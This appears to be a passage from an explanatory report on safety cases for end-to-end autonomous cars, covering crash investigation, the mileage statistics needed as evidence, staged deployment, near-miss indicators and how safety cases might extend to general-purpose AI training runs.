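Crashes of end-to-end cars would also be harder to investigate. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could trace part of the failure to a rule for handling changes in an object's class, and Uber then corrected that rule. In an end-to-end car, investigators might have the sensor data and the resulting commands but no record of any object's class, and the developers might have no single rule to correct.

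Developers can train such a network to draw boxes around people as an extra output, which gives engineers something to inspect. But the network's driving commands need not depend on the boxes, so a correct box does not guarantee that the car will brake. A separate safeguard, such as a lidar monitor that looks for any solid object in the car's path, works the same way whatever software is driving.

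Japan proposes that regulators identify the issues, discuss them and possible special requirements, and only then amend the rules. For now, the safety case for an end-to-end car has to rest mainly on tests of the whole vehicle, external safeguards and monitoring after release.

### Evidence that arrives after the harm

Critics of the system view object that its best evidence, a fleet's crash record, comes only after crashes have happened. Showing that a fleet's death rate is no worse than that of human drivers would take 275 million miles of driving. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would be involved in three deaths on average over that distance. The people at risk include pedestrians who have not agreed to take part.

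Defenders can answer that human drivers covering the same miles would also be involved in about three deaths. That is a good answer if the fleet is as safe as human drivers, which is what the driving is supposed to establish. If the fleet is ten times as dangerous, the public learns this through deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

A better reply is staged deployment. The maker starts with a few cars at low speed in a small area, perhaps with trained operators, and expands only if the results are good. Suppose tests and simulation have established only that the death rate is below one per million miles, a limit about 90 times the human rate. The expected number of deaths in a first stage of 50,000 miles would then be at most 0.05, so the maker can limit the expected harm without knowing the true rate.

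Such a stage provides almost no evidence about deaths, however. Driving 50,000 miles without a death supports an upper limit of one death per 17,000 miles or so, which is far weaker than what the maker already knew. Decisions to expand must therefore rely on more frequent events, such as near misses and sudden braking. The European Commission has tested some of these indicators on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning that it ranks a random crash as riskier than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

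These indicators could give useful warning of rear-end collisions. They would be less useful when the car never detects a pedestrian who happens to step back in time, since the distance to the vehicle ahead might look normal. To find such cases, a person or a better detector has to review the recordings.

Each stage also needs its own safety case. Uber's test car in Tempe was at an early stage and relied on a human operator as its safeguard, but that safeguard failed. Good results in a dry suburb are weak evidence of safety in a snowy city, so a maker that changes the setting at each stage has to reassess how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

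### Models without a stated use

The system view is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and do many other tasks. A car maker can state the roads, speeds and weather a vehicle is designed for, but a company that releases a model for almost any purpose can't describe its conditions of use so narrowly. Without such a description, nobody can estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise.

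In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models, may continue. At that point, the finished model has no users or record of harm. Staged release can limit damage after training, but it can't protect anyone from dangers that arise during training. The safety case would have to rely on tests of the partly trained model, experience with earlier models and safeguards around the training computers.
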